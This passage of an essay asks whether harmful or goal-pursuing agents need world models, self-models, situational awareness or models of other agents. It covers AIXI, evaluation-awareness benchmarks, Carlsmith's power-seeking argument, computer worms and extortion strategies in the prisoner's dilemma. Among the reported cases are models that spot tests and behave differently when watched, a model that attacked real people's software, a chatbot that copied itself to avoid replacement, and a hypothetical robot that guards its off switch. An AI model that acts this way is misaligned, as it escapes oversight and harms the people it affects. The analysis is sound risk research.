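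Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied this problem in "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (2016). Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Death then counts as a reward of zero. An agent that expects 0.5 points on each of ten more steps prefers living, at 5 points, to dying, at 0. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −5, and the agent will look for a way to die. This change would make no difference to an agent that couldn't die. They also proved that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives, since each further step rules out the programs that predicted it would be dead by then.

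An agent can therefore have an excellent world model without a self-model, and its attitude to its own survival can then depend on an arbitrary choice in how it is scored. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that an agent needs a self-model, because it assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. Such an agent can never be destroyed, so it has no use for a model of what would destroy it.

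### Constantin's claim and the bacterium

In her April 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", the writer Sarah Constantin argued that machine learning was not on track to produce agents, which would need world models, an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in the concepts used to describe them. She withdrew much of this in a follow-up, *Rethinking AI*, and now expected the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She had assumed that nobody would pay for difficult and unfashionable approaches, such as training robots with AI, but investors later put 675 million dollars into the robot maker Figure AI alone.

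She kept two of her doubts. She thought mastery of the physical world requires interaction with it, so a model trained only on existing text and data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She also thought there is something special about pursuing goals, though she did not claim to understand it fully. She thought it might include awareness of one's own existence, and that an AI system would need this before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. In her view, no AI system of that time had it.

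Without the word "robustly", the claim fails for bacteria. *E. coli* escapes harmful chemicals, such as acids, by reversing the rule that leads it to sugar, so that it tumbles more often as the concentration rises. It also takes in more sugar than it can immediately use and stores some of the surplus. It protects itself and gathers resources without representing itself as one thing among others. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is a similar case.

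The word "robustly" makes the claim much more plausible. *E. coli* steers using five kinds of chemical receptor, and it will swim towards sugar laced with a poison that none of them detects. Natural selection may eventually produce bacteria that avoid the poison, but only after many others have died. People also cannot sense carbon monoxide, the gas that injured DF, but someone who reads about it can buy an alarm the same day. That requires knowing what the gas does to people, and knowing that one is a person who sleeps in the room next to the boiler.

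Constantin's claim is therefore probably right for threats that neither evolution nor training has prepared an agent for, if "awareness of one's own existence" means situational awareness. The agent needs information about what it depends on and what would stop it from working, but it may not need to represent this as information about itself. An approximation of AIXI that had learned to guard the cabinet would be well protected against other robots with screwdrivers, but poorly equipped to decide whether to let somebody copy it onto a second computer. If Constantin means phenomenal consciousness, neither the bacterium nor the carbon monoxide alarm supports her, because buying the alarm depends on what the person knows, and whether knowing it must feel like anything is a separate question.

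### What AI systems can tell about their own situation

Language models learn a lot about language models from their training text, and researchers now measure how much of this information the models can apply to themselves. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a model can tell what it knows. The model first answers a question, then in a separate turn says yes or no when asked whether it was able to answer correctly. To do this well, it needs at least a minimal model of its own abilities.

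Most recent work concerns a different ability, telling a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models read records of AI systems at work and judge whether each came from a test. The usual score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored above 0.75. In an earlier benchmark of 1,000 records from 61 sources, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents carrying out tasks.

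Other researchers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested while the test is under way. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the paper behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

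The 96% should be read as carefully as GY's answers, because it combines how well the model recognises tests with how readily it suspects them. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% in AISI's laboratory even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. To separate ability from suspicion, one would also have to know how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test when real people are using it. Like GY's choice between two intervals, the scores from *EvalDetectBench* don't have this problem, because they depend only on how a model ranks tests against real use.

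Wrongly suspecting a test can have serious results. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Like the file-archiving agents that moved files they could correctly describe as locked, it had information about its situation that did not guide its actions.

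In newer models such information does seem to affect behaviour. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits for signs that they were treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether the models behaved better or worse as a result.

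Another blogger, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of its attempts at one task, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with 57% before and 53% after. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But because it comes from an intervention, it is better evidence that Fable 5.2 uses the information that it is being tested than remarks in the model's reasoning are.

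Current models therefore have some situational awareness, more than the networked heating controller and more than models had a few months ago. This awareness is patchy. A person who can tell an exam from a day at work can nearly always tell that other people are real, but a model may have one of these abilities without the other.

### Why these scores are not evidence of experience

These tests all measure whether a system has certain information about itself and uses it. A system with the same information but no experiences would get the same scores, just as the heating controller switches to its saved schedule without feeling cut off. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly separates situational awareness from sentience. He finds situational awareness in AI systems frightening, whether or not they are sentient, because it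 is a symptom of something complex that nobody can fully explain or predict.

When a model writes "I may be being tested," that is weak evidence of awareness, because its training text is full of people noticing things and of discussions about testing AI, and further training has rewarded some ways of writing about itself over others. Researchers can compare what GY reports on his blind side with what he reports on the side where nobody doubts that he sees, and they have still argued for decades about whether he has any experience on the blind side. They can't make that comparison for a language model, because no part of one is known to be conscious.

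Higher-order theories provide one credible link between self-knowledge and experience. According to these theories, a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as having that perception. If such a theory is right, some kinds of self-model would matter a great deal. But the theories concern a system's representation of its own perceptions as they happen, whereas most of the tests measure whether a model can recognise an evaluation. The questions in *AwarenessBench* about what a model knows come closer, because they concern the model's own states. But a model could do well on them by having learned that language models usually get questions about obscure football results wrong, without representing its own internal states.

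## Whether a system without a world model or awareness could threaten people

Someone who hears that an AI system has no experiences, or that it only predicts text, may conclude that it can't do people much harm. Set out as premises, the reasoning is:

1. A system is seriously dangerous only if it makes plans against people.
2. Making such plans requires a world model, or awareness, or both.
3. This system has neither.
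4. So this system is not seriously dangerous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. The second premise's claim about world models is true by definition, since planning uses a predictive world model, but its claim about awareness is disputed.

### Searle on machines without motives

In 2014 the philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle accepted that consciousness often doesn't matter. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, we don't need to care whether it experiences the flight. But he argued that a machine that maliciously set out to destroy us would need a real motive, and that without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real."

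MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Searle's review at length. Searle argued that Garry Kasparov had to be conscious of playing chess and of the threats to his pieces, while Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, was conscious of nothing and so did not literally play chess. For the same reason, he thought, computers have no motives and will not rise up and kill us by themselves, but he allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone they recognise as human.

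Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answered that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A self-driving car can run somebody over whether or not it is conscious. MIRI's reply describes a hypothetical person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this, and would hardly care whether it meets a definition of "chess player".

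The best-known reply of this kind comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It is that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would not be reassured by the claim that machines can't have goals. In its simplest form, such a missile steers much like Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires, turning towards whichever side is hotter, so it needs no predictive world model either. The theorem about myopic agents allows this, because whether the missile achieves its goal of turning towards the heat depends only on its next action.

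A missile is dangerous without being conscious. This is consistent with Searle's view, since his exception covers weapons that people design and fire. A 2012 accident at the American trading firm Knight Capital is harder to reconcile with his view, because the firm's trading programs had no motives and nobody at the firm wanted the result. Faulty code led the programs to make millions of automatic decisions in 45 minutes, which lost the firm 440 million dollars.

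Searle could reply that this was a malfunction, like a dam bursting, and that he was writing about machines that rise up. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has given a reason to think that a malfunction could come to look like an uprising. When a system's instructions leave out some quantities, it will often push those to extremes as it optimises the rest. Suppose a homeowner tells a heating controller to keep the bedroom at 19 degrees as cheaply as possible. Because the instruction leaves out the other rooms, the controller turns off their radiators, and in January the kitchen pipes freeze and burst. A more capable controller would find more ways to cut the bill, such as altering the meter readings. It would bear the owner no malice, but the owner would have to work harder and harder to prevent the damage.

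VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, quotes another of Russell's examples. You study a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious while it runs doesn't change your prediction. The example assumes that you can already tell what the program will do, in which case you don't need to ask Searle's question about motives. Consciousness might still be useful evidence when you can't predict the behaviour.

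One can also accept Searle's view of machines and still worry about them. Searle's review also covered a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who agreed in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know anything, and called them no cleverer than a toaster. He thought the pressing problem was that our surroundings allow such systems to achieve more and more. Bostrom had taken no position on whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious.

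### Machines that do not care whether they survive

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) offers a newer version of the reassurance, based on the will to survive. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist cognitive scientist, disagrees. He argues that things matter to a living cell because it must constantly rebuild itself from what it takes in, so its existence depends on what it does, whereas a chatbot's answers don't affect whether it holds together.

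Di Paolo imagines a robot to which things would matter. Its skills fade when it doesn't use them, but using them makes it overheat. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a robot would put its own existence before anybody's instructions, which would make it less useful to its owner.

Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but an agent can protect itself without caring, as an approximation of AIXI does when it guards the cabinet that holds its computer. The magazine also describes a test by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Hinton's audiences have heard a more alarming version of it. In the test, a chatbot learned that its operators were about to replace it and copied itself to another server. The researchers had told it to promote renewable energy at all costs, and had given it an email that explained the replacement and how it might copy itself.

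The magazine takes these instructions as evidence that the chatbot had no will of its own, and they are equally good evidence that it didn't need one to act as it did. A forceful instruction was enough, and any chatbot user can write one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is as sceptical as Di Paolo about machines wanting to live, told the magazine that a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

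Mitchell objects that people don't behave as Hinton's argument implies. Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not first try to gather all the resources in the world. That is true, but that person also wants to keep friends, stay out of prison and be back in time for a meeting. The example suggests that an agent with many ordinary concerns will pursue any one of them moderately. Whether a particular AI system has such concerns, or anything that serves the same purpose, depends on how its developers trained it.

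### How consciousness might still affect the danger

VanRullen argues that the threat from an AI system depends mainly on its intelligence, by which he means its ability to achieve goals. A weak system would still be weak if it were made conscious. But he allows that consciousness could matter indirectly in two ways.

VanRullen raises the possibility that a conscious system would feel empathy and so be less willing to hurt people, but he notes that the main threats to humanity's survival so far have come from humans, who are capable of empathy. Some abilities, such as general reasoning, may also depend on consciousness. If they do, companies competing to build the most capable systems would end up making conscious ones, perhaps without meaning to. A lack of consciousness would then be reassuring, because it would be a sign of limited ability. But this sign would have little practical use,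 because it is far easier to test what a system can do than whether it has experiences.

What people and machines believe about consciousness may matter too. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends building AI systems that are provably not conscious and know it, because they would have less reason to put their own interests first. A system that believed it was conscious might decide that it ought to have all resources, since it could benefit from them far more than people could, and then conclude that killing everyone was morally right. The paper accepts that people could still use non-conscious systems in extremely dangerous ways. VanRullen mentions the opposite danger, that people might mistreat a conscious system and give an otherwise harmless machine a reason to turn on them.

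A lack of experiences can make a system more dangerous in some ways and less in others, and we have no way to measure the size of these effects, so knowing that a system lacks experiences tells us little about how dangerous it is. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* warns that people who wait for machines to become conscious before taking the danger seriously will neglect problems that already exist.

### Smallpox and the Slammer worm

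The first premise, that serious danger requires plans against people, is false for diseases. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, but a virus has no plans and is inactive outside a cell. Its surface fits certain human cells, so in a sense it carries information about them, but this is a model of only the least demanding grade.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, are a closer comparison with AI. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread across the internet. It was 376 bytes long, about as much text as three or four English sentences. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become more than 65,000 in about two and a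 quarter minutes. The copies soon clogged the networks, which slowed their spread, but the worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. It led airlines to cancel flights, made cash machines fail and interfered with elections. The harm came from the volume of traffic and from database servers going out of service, although the worm contained no instruction to damage anything. It had no map of the internet and did not wait to find out whether an attempt to infect a machine had succeeded. It barely counts as an agent, because it took in less information about its surroundings than a thermostat does.

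People who find the argument reassuring can fairly reply that such threats are narrow and don't adapt. Slammer could infect only machines with a particular flaw in their database software, and Microsoft had released a patch for it about six months earlier. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This came too late to limit infections, as Moore and colleagues point out, but it relieved the networks, and Slammer could not look for another way through. Smallpox could not respond either when health workers found each case and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural infection was in 1977.

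But the adaptation can also come from outside the system. Suppose that a billion copies of a virus are circulating in a patient's body and that one in a million has a mutation that protects it from a new drug. The drug removes almost all the virus but leaves a thousand resistant copies, which multiply even though none of them predicted the drug. HIV escapes single drugs in much this way, which is why doctors prescribe several at once. Computer worms can be adapted by their human programmers. When defenders cut off the channel through which a later worm, Conficker, received instructions, its programmers soon released a version designed to get round the block.

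This reply refutes the claim that a threat without a model can't adapt, but evolution is a limited substitute for planning, as it was for the bacteria exposed to a poison they could not detect. Smallpox never evolved resistance to the vaccine. A threat that lacks a model is therefore easier to defeat, although people did not defeat smallpox until 1977.

### Why Carlsmith requires planning

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined whether AI systems could permanently take power away from nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restricted the argument to systems with three properties:

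- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy;
- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives;
- strategic awareness, meaning that these models are accurate about what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

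He argued that people will probably be able to build such systems by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argued that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that only look good enough to use. Some of the systems that only look good enough might then seek power and succeed. He multiplied his rough probabilities for each step and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

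The delivery robot shows why he includes the last two properties. Suppose its only objective is to deliver parcels. If its model covers corridors and doors but not its own off switch, it may knock people over while moving fast, but it has no reason to keep them away from the switch. If the model also includes the fact that the robot can't deliver anything when switched off, a plan that keeps people away from the switch will score better than one that doesn't. Power is useful for nearly any objective, but a planner can take this into account only if its model includes it.

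Strategic awareness in this sense is part of a world model and has nothing to do with experiences. Carlsmith's test is whether a system could answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use the same model to make plans. AlphaGo plans, but it fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. Thermostats don't plan, and neither does a program that merely writes out a business plan on request. A system that only comes close to planning also counts if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, so the argument can apply to a machine with no part labelled "planner". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly concludes that a completely unconscious system could be a risk if it can tell when people are watching and changes its behaviour accordingly.

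A system that doesn't meet Carlsmith's conditions can still be dangerous, just as a careful driver with new tyres can still crash on a dry road. Carlsmith says there are many other ways to worry about AI, but he argues that systems that don't seek power are less worrying. The harm they do is more easily limited by the power they already have, and they won't try to keep that power when people step in, so people should usually notice and correct the problem before it threatens everyone.

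This is the best defence of the first premise if "seriously dangerous" means dangerous to humanity as a whole, but it is less convincing for smaller disasters. A system that runs a country's electricity supply already has great power, and the Slammer worm had reached nearly all the machines it could infect long before anybody intervened.

### When people supply the plan

Carlsmith treats planning and strategic awareness as properties of the machine, but a person could supply both to a machine that lacks them. Someone who wants to seize power could use a system that is superb at finding software flaws and writing persuasive messages but cannot plan beyond the task in front of it. That person could break the project into tasks, assign them one at a time, and decide when to act and when to stay hidden. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, is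 a similar case. Its makers studied the plant and spent years preparing the attack, and the program carried out their plan.

An institution could make a highly capable system dangerous through its own failures, without any malice. A government department might use one to set prices or allocate medicines, choose a poor measure of success, and ignore complaints because the measure keeps improving.

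Someone defending Carlsmith could correctly reply that the would-be dictator and the machine together have all three properties. But then looking inside the machine and finding no planner would not show that the pair is safe. The reply also leaves out some differences that make a human planner easier to defend against. A human can direct only so many machines at once, has to communicate with them and with any accomplices, and may leave evidence that the police can find. Laws can also deter a person. Carlsmith and VanRullen both reasonably set misuse aside to study dangers that come from the AI system itself, so their conclusions don't show that a system without plans of its own is harmless no matter who uses it.

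### A text predictor that writes an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the blogger Veedrac imagines a developer who has tried hard to avoid building an agent. The developer's system is a very intelligent text predictor with no wants, no memory from one question to the next and no idea of itself as a particular machine. It can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time.

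The developer asks the system for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it names two online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, it replies with a few lines of code. If somebody ran this code, it would query the system for a list of ideas, query it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs. The system produces the code because it is good at answering questions and a small agent is a good answer to this question, not because it wants to become an agent.

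The developer doesn't run the code, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if it had run. The programs might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, some of them detect that they are uncoordinated and write better versions of the original code. One branch starts keeping records, shuts down its rivals and goes on improving. The text predictor itself never changes, and all the new development happens in the code around it. By "optimality" Veedrac means being extremely good at finding answers. The title expresses the view that the danger comes from this ability, and that agents are just the most effective means within reach.

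One reader objected that optimality and agency are the same thing, because an agent is something that optimises coherently. Veedrac answered that the line that best fits the points on a chart is optimal but doesn't optimise anything. The distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the code can hurt people only once somebody runs it, and then there is an agent. Veedrac accepts that it is easier to abstain from running the code when the system isn't trying to get people to run it.

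The early part of the story has proved more realistic than the developer's caution. In 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which repeatedly called a language model to break a goal into tasks and carry them out. It often repeated steps without making progress, but many people were happy to run it. The later part of the story, in which the code improves itself without limit, describes what might happen but isn't evidence that it would.

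The example also counters only some forms of the reassuring argument. Veedrac's system lacks a self-model, long-term plans and presumably experiences, but it has a world model, because it must contain information about what the code would do in order to recommend it. The story therefore gives no reason to fear a system that has no information about the consequences of actions. Smallpox and Slammer are better examples of that danger.

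### What each kind of harm requires

Whether the first two premises are true depends on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Example | World model the system needs | Awareness the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Knight Capital's trading programs | None, if it controls something important | None |
| Spread | Smallpox, Slammer | None, if it copies itself faster than people can respond | None |
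| Targeted attack | Heat-seeking missile | None, if it can sense the target and steer towards it; a predictive model if the target hides or changes its defences, unless people do the planning | None, or situational awareness if it has to avoid discovery by itself |
| Lasting seizure of power | Carlsmith's scenario | A broad predictive model that it uses to plan, unless people do the planning | Situational awareness, unless people supply it |

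The last column omits phenomenal consciousness because nobody has shown that any of these harms requires it. If VanRullen's second possibility is correct, consciousness might be necessary for the most capable systems.

The reassuring argument is most convincing for a lasting seizure of power by a machine acting alone. People will try to stop such a machine in ways its designers did not foresee, and a fixed set of responses is unlikely to cope with all of them. For the same reason, Constantin's view that robust self-protection requires awareness of one's own existence is plausible here. The argument gives almost no reassurance about accidents and things that spread, because the danger there depends on how much the system controls, how fast it acts and whether anyone can turn it off in time.

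### Whether a given system lacks a model

Even if the first two premises hold, someone still has to show that the third is true of the system in question. It is usually false for the leading AI agents of 2026. Quanta Magazine notes, in an otherwise reassuring essay, that such agents carry out multi-step plans by acting on their digital surroundings. When Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software supply during AISI's security test, it was pursuing a goal through a series of steps, even though it misjudged who would be harmed.

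Other systems may well satisfy the third premise, but knowing how engineers built or trained a system is not enough to establish this, as the Sokoban network showed. Carlsmith likewise does not assume that people can easily tell whether a system is planning. Investigators would need to examine the system's behaviour and, where possible, its internals.

Testers would also have to test the system as people use it. A text predictor with no memory of its last answer may fail every test for planning on its own. If a developer then gives it a file for notes, a loop that calls it again after each step, and the password to a bank account, the earlier results no longer apply.

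## Whether pursuing a goal requires modelling other agents

An agent can sometimes pursue a goal among other agents without modelling them. A householder whose housemate keeps opening the windows can manage by turning up the heating, without predicting what the housemate will do. A model of other agents might still seem necessary because, unlike doors and boilers, they may change their behaviour to help or thwart the agent. A delivery robot, for example, has a reason to keep people away from its off switch only because somebody might press it.

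### What predicting others is worth

Turning up the heating works whatever the housemate does, but often the right action depends on what other people do. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they pass easily if both keep left or both keep right, and block each other otherwise. If each only reacts to where the other is standing, they may block each other several times in a row. Someone who can predict that the other person will keep left has to step aside only once.

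People can make such predictions without knowing what is happening in each other's brains. Dennett calls the method the intentional stance. You treat the other as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. In *True Believers*, he imagines a contest between a person and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. They listen to a woman on the telephone telling her husband to pick up wine on his way home with his boss. The person immediately predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same prediction, and can't see how the person managed without one.

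The intentional stance also works on a chess program. An opponent who has never seen the program's code can predict that it will take an undefended queen. The opponent needs to know only the position on the board and that the program plays to win.

Some researchers think primates are clever because such predictions are valuable, an idea known as the social intelligence hypothesis. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes are so intelligent when daily life in the wild seems to demand so little of them. Gorillas, for instance, live surrounded by food. Humphrey suggested that an ape's hardest problems are other apes, who compete, form alliances and adjust to what it does. If some members of a group become cleverer, the others face a harder problem, so intelligence could keep increasing.

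The evidence that primates evolved larger brains to deal with social life is mixed. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because they must remember where and when fruit ripens.

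Even if Humphrey was right about primates, other kinds of agent might manage a social life differently. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others, and use them to predict behaviour, a theory of mind. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that very simple automata, which follow fixed rules for moving between a few internal states, can evolve to cooperate, coordinate and fight. Unless these automata have a theory of mind, basic social behaviour does not require one.

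A theory of mind can also be a waste of effort. Gurney describes an American defence research programme that built AI coaches to help search-and-rescue teams by reasoning about what team members were thinking. The teams could do well at the test tasks without much social interaction, so this reasoning added little. In simulated negotiations, reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable situations but was a handicap in simpler ones.

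### Playing safely without a model of the opponent

Game theory can show more exactly what an agent model adds. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors, gaining 1 point for a win and losing 1 for a loss, against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If you choose each move by rolling a die, with two faces for each move, you will win, lose and draw equally often, for an average of 0 points a round. If you always play paper, you will beat rock half the time and lose to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25 points a round.

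You need to know the opponent's habits to choose paper, but not to use the die. With the die, you will also average 0 against any opponent, even one who knows exactly how you play. Playing paper is riskier. After 100 rounds you will have earned about 25 points, but an opponent who was luring you can then switch to scissors and win them all back in the next 25 rounds.

Rolling the die is an equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game, a player needs a model of the opponent to exploit the opponent's mistakes, but not to avoid being exploited. Whoever works out the equilibrium has to consider how a perfect opponent would reply, but a player can follow the strategy by rolling the die, without doing that calculation.

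The guarantee holds for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The corridor is not such a game. Both people keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, so a person who keeps left can still collide with someone who keeps right.

The guarantee can also fail with three players. Suppose each of them shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a pound. If all three toss coins, nobody gains or loses on average. But if two of them secretly agree on a random sequence of sides to show together, the third will differ from them half the time and lose an average of a pound a round. No way of playing, including tossing a coin, would reduce this loss unless the third player could predict the sequence. Equilibrium methods may still work well in practice with more players. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals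 at six-player poker without adjusting to their individual habits, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

Outside games of pure conflict, an agent can get some protection by keeping track of its own results. For each of its actions, it can check whether it would have earned more by taking some other action every time it took that one. If the average gain from every such swap shrinks towards zero, the agent has "no swap regret". *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that an opponent cannot manipulate such a learner, in the sense that the opponent can earn no more per round in the long run than by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best response.

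This protection can take a very long time to work, and games with private information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions. The protection also depends on the learning rule. Some learners nearly always choose whichever action would have done best so far, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites an earlier proof that an opponent can keep gaining at their expense for as long as the game lasts.

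### A fixed rule that extorts

Without modelling anyone, a strategy can gain its user an advantage over an opponent as well as keep its user safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that when the same two players meet repeatedly, one can force an unfair division on the other, which researchers had assumed was impossible.

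Their extortioner cooperates with a fixed probability for each outcome of the previous round. The table shows each player's surplus, which is the number of points above the 1 point each gets when neither cooperates.

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Probability that the extortioner now cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
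| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities look arbitrary, but they all come from one formula. Let $c$ be 1 if the extortioner cooperated in the previous round and 0 if not, let $p$ be the probability that the extortioner cooperates now, and let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be the extortioner's and the opponent's scores in the previous round. Then

$$p - c = \frac{(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)}{26}$$

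For example, if both cooperated, the right-hand side is (2 − 6)/26 = −2/13, so $p$ is 11/13. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the left-hand side has to average zero. The right-hand side must then average zero too, so the extortioner's average surplus is three times the opponent's.

This is true however the opponent plays. An opponent who always cooperates scores about 1.91 a round, while the extortioner scores about 3.73. One who tosses a coin scores about 1.52, and the extortioner 2.56. One who always defects leaves both players with 1. To score more, an opponent therefore has to cooperate more, which raises the extortioner's score three times as fast as the opponent's own. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who repeatedly made small changes that improved their own scores, and all of them ended up giving the extortioner the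 maximum score, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

The extortioner does not represent the opponent's goals, beliefs or habits. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory would not help the opponent. They write that the extortioner can "go to lunch" and leave the strategy running against an opponent who merely adapts.

They add that an opponent with a theory of mind is different. By "theory of mind" they mean only that the opponent regards the extortioner as someone who might change strategy in response. Such an opponent can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of getting better terms. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has stopped paying attention, so a model of the extortioner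 helps the opponent here only if it is accurate about whether the extortioner is paying attention.

A learner with no swap regret also escapes extortion. In any single round, defecting earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, so this learner ends up defecting almost always. As a result, it earns only about 1 point a round, when it could have earned 1.91 by giving in to the extortioner.

### What happens when extortioners meet

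Extortion seems less effective in a population, where a successful strategy spreads and so meets copies of itself more often. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a collection of comments on Press and Dyson's paper, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that if two players each insist on twice the other's surplus, neither gets any. They objected to the word "evolutionary" in the paper's title because evolution requires a population, and Press and Dyson's opponents adapt as individuals.

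Later work supported the objection. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), generous strategies, which forgive an opponent's defections, come to dominate evolving populations. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then don't meet each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortioners can also succeed if they recognise their own kind and treat others differently. This requires some information about what kind of player they are facing, which is at least the beginning of an agent model.

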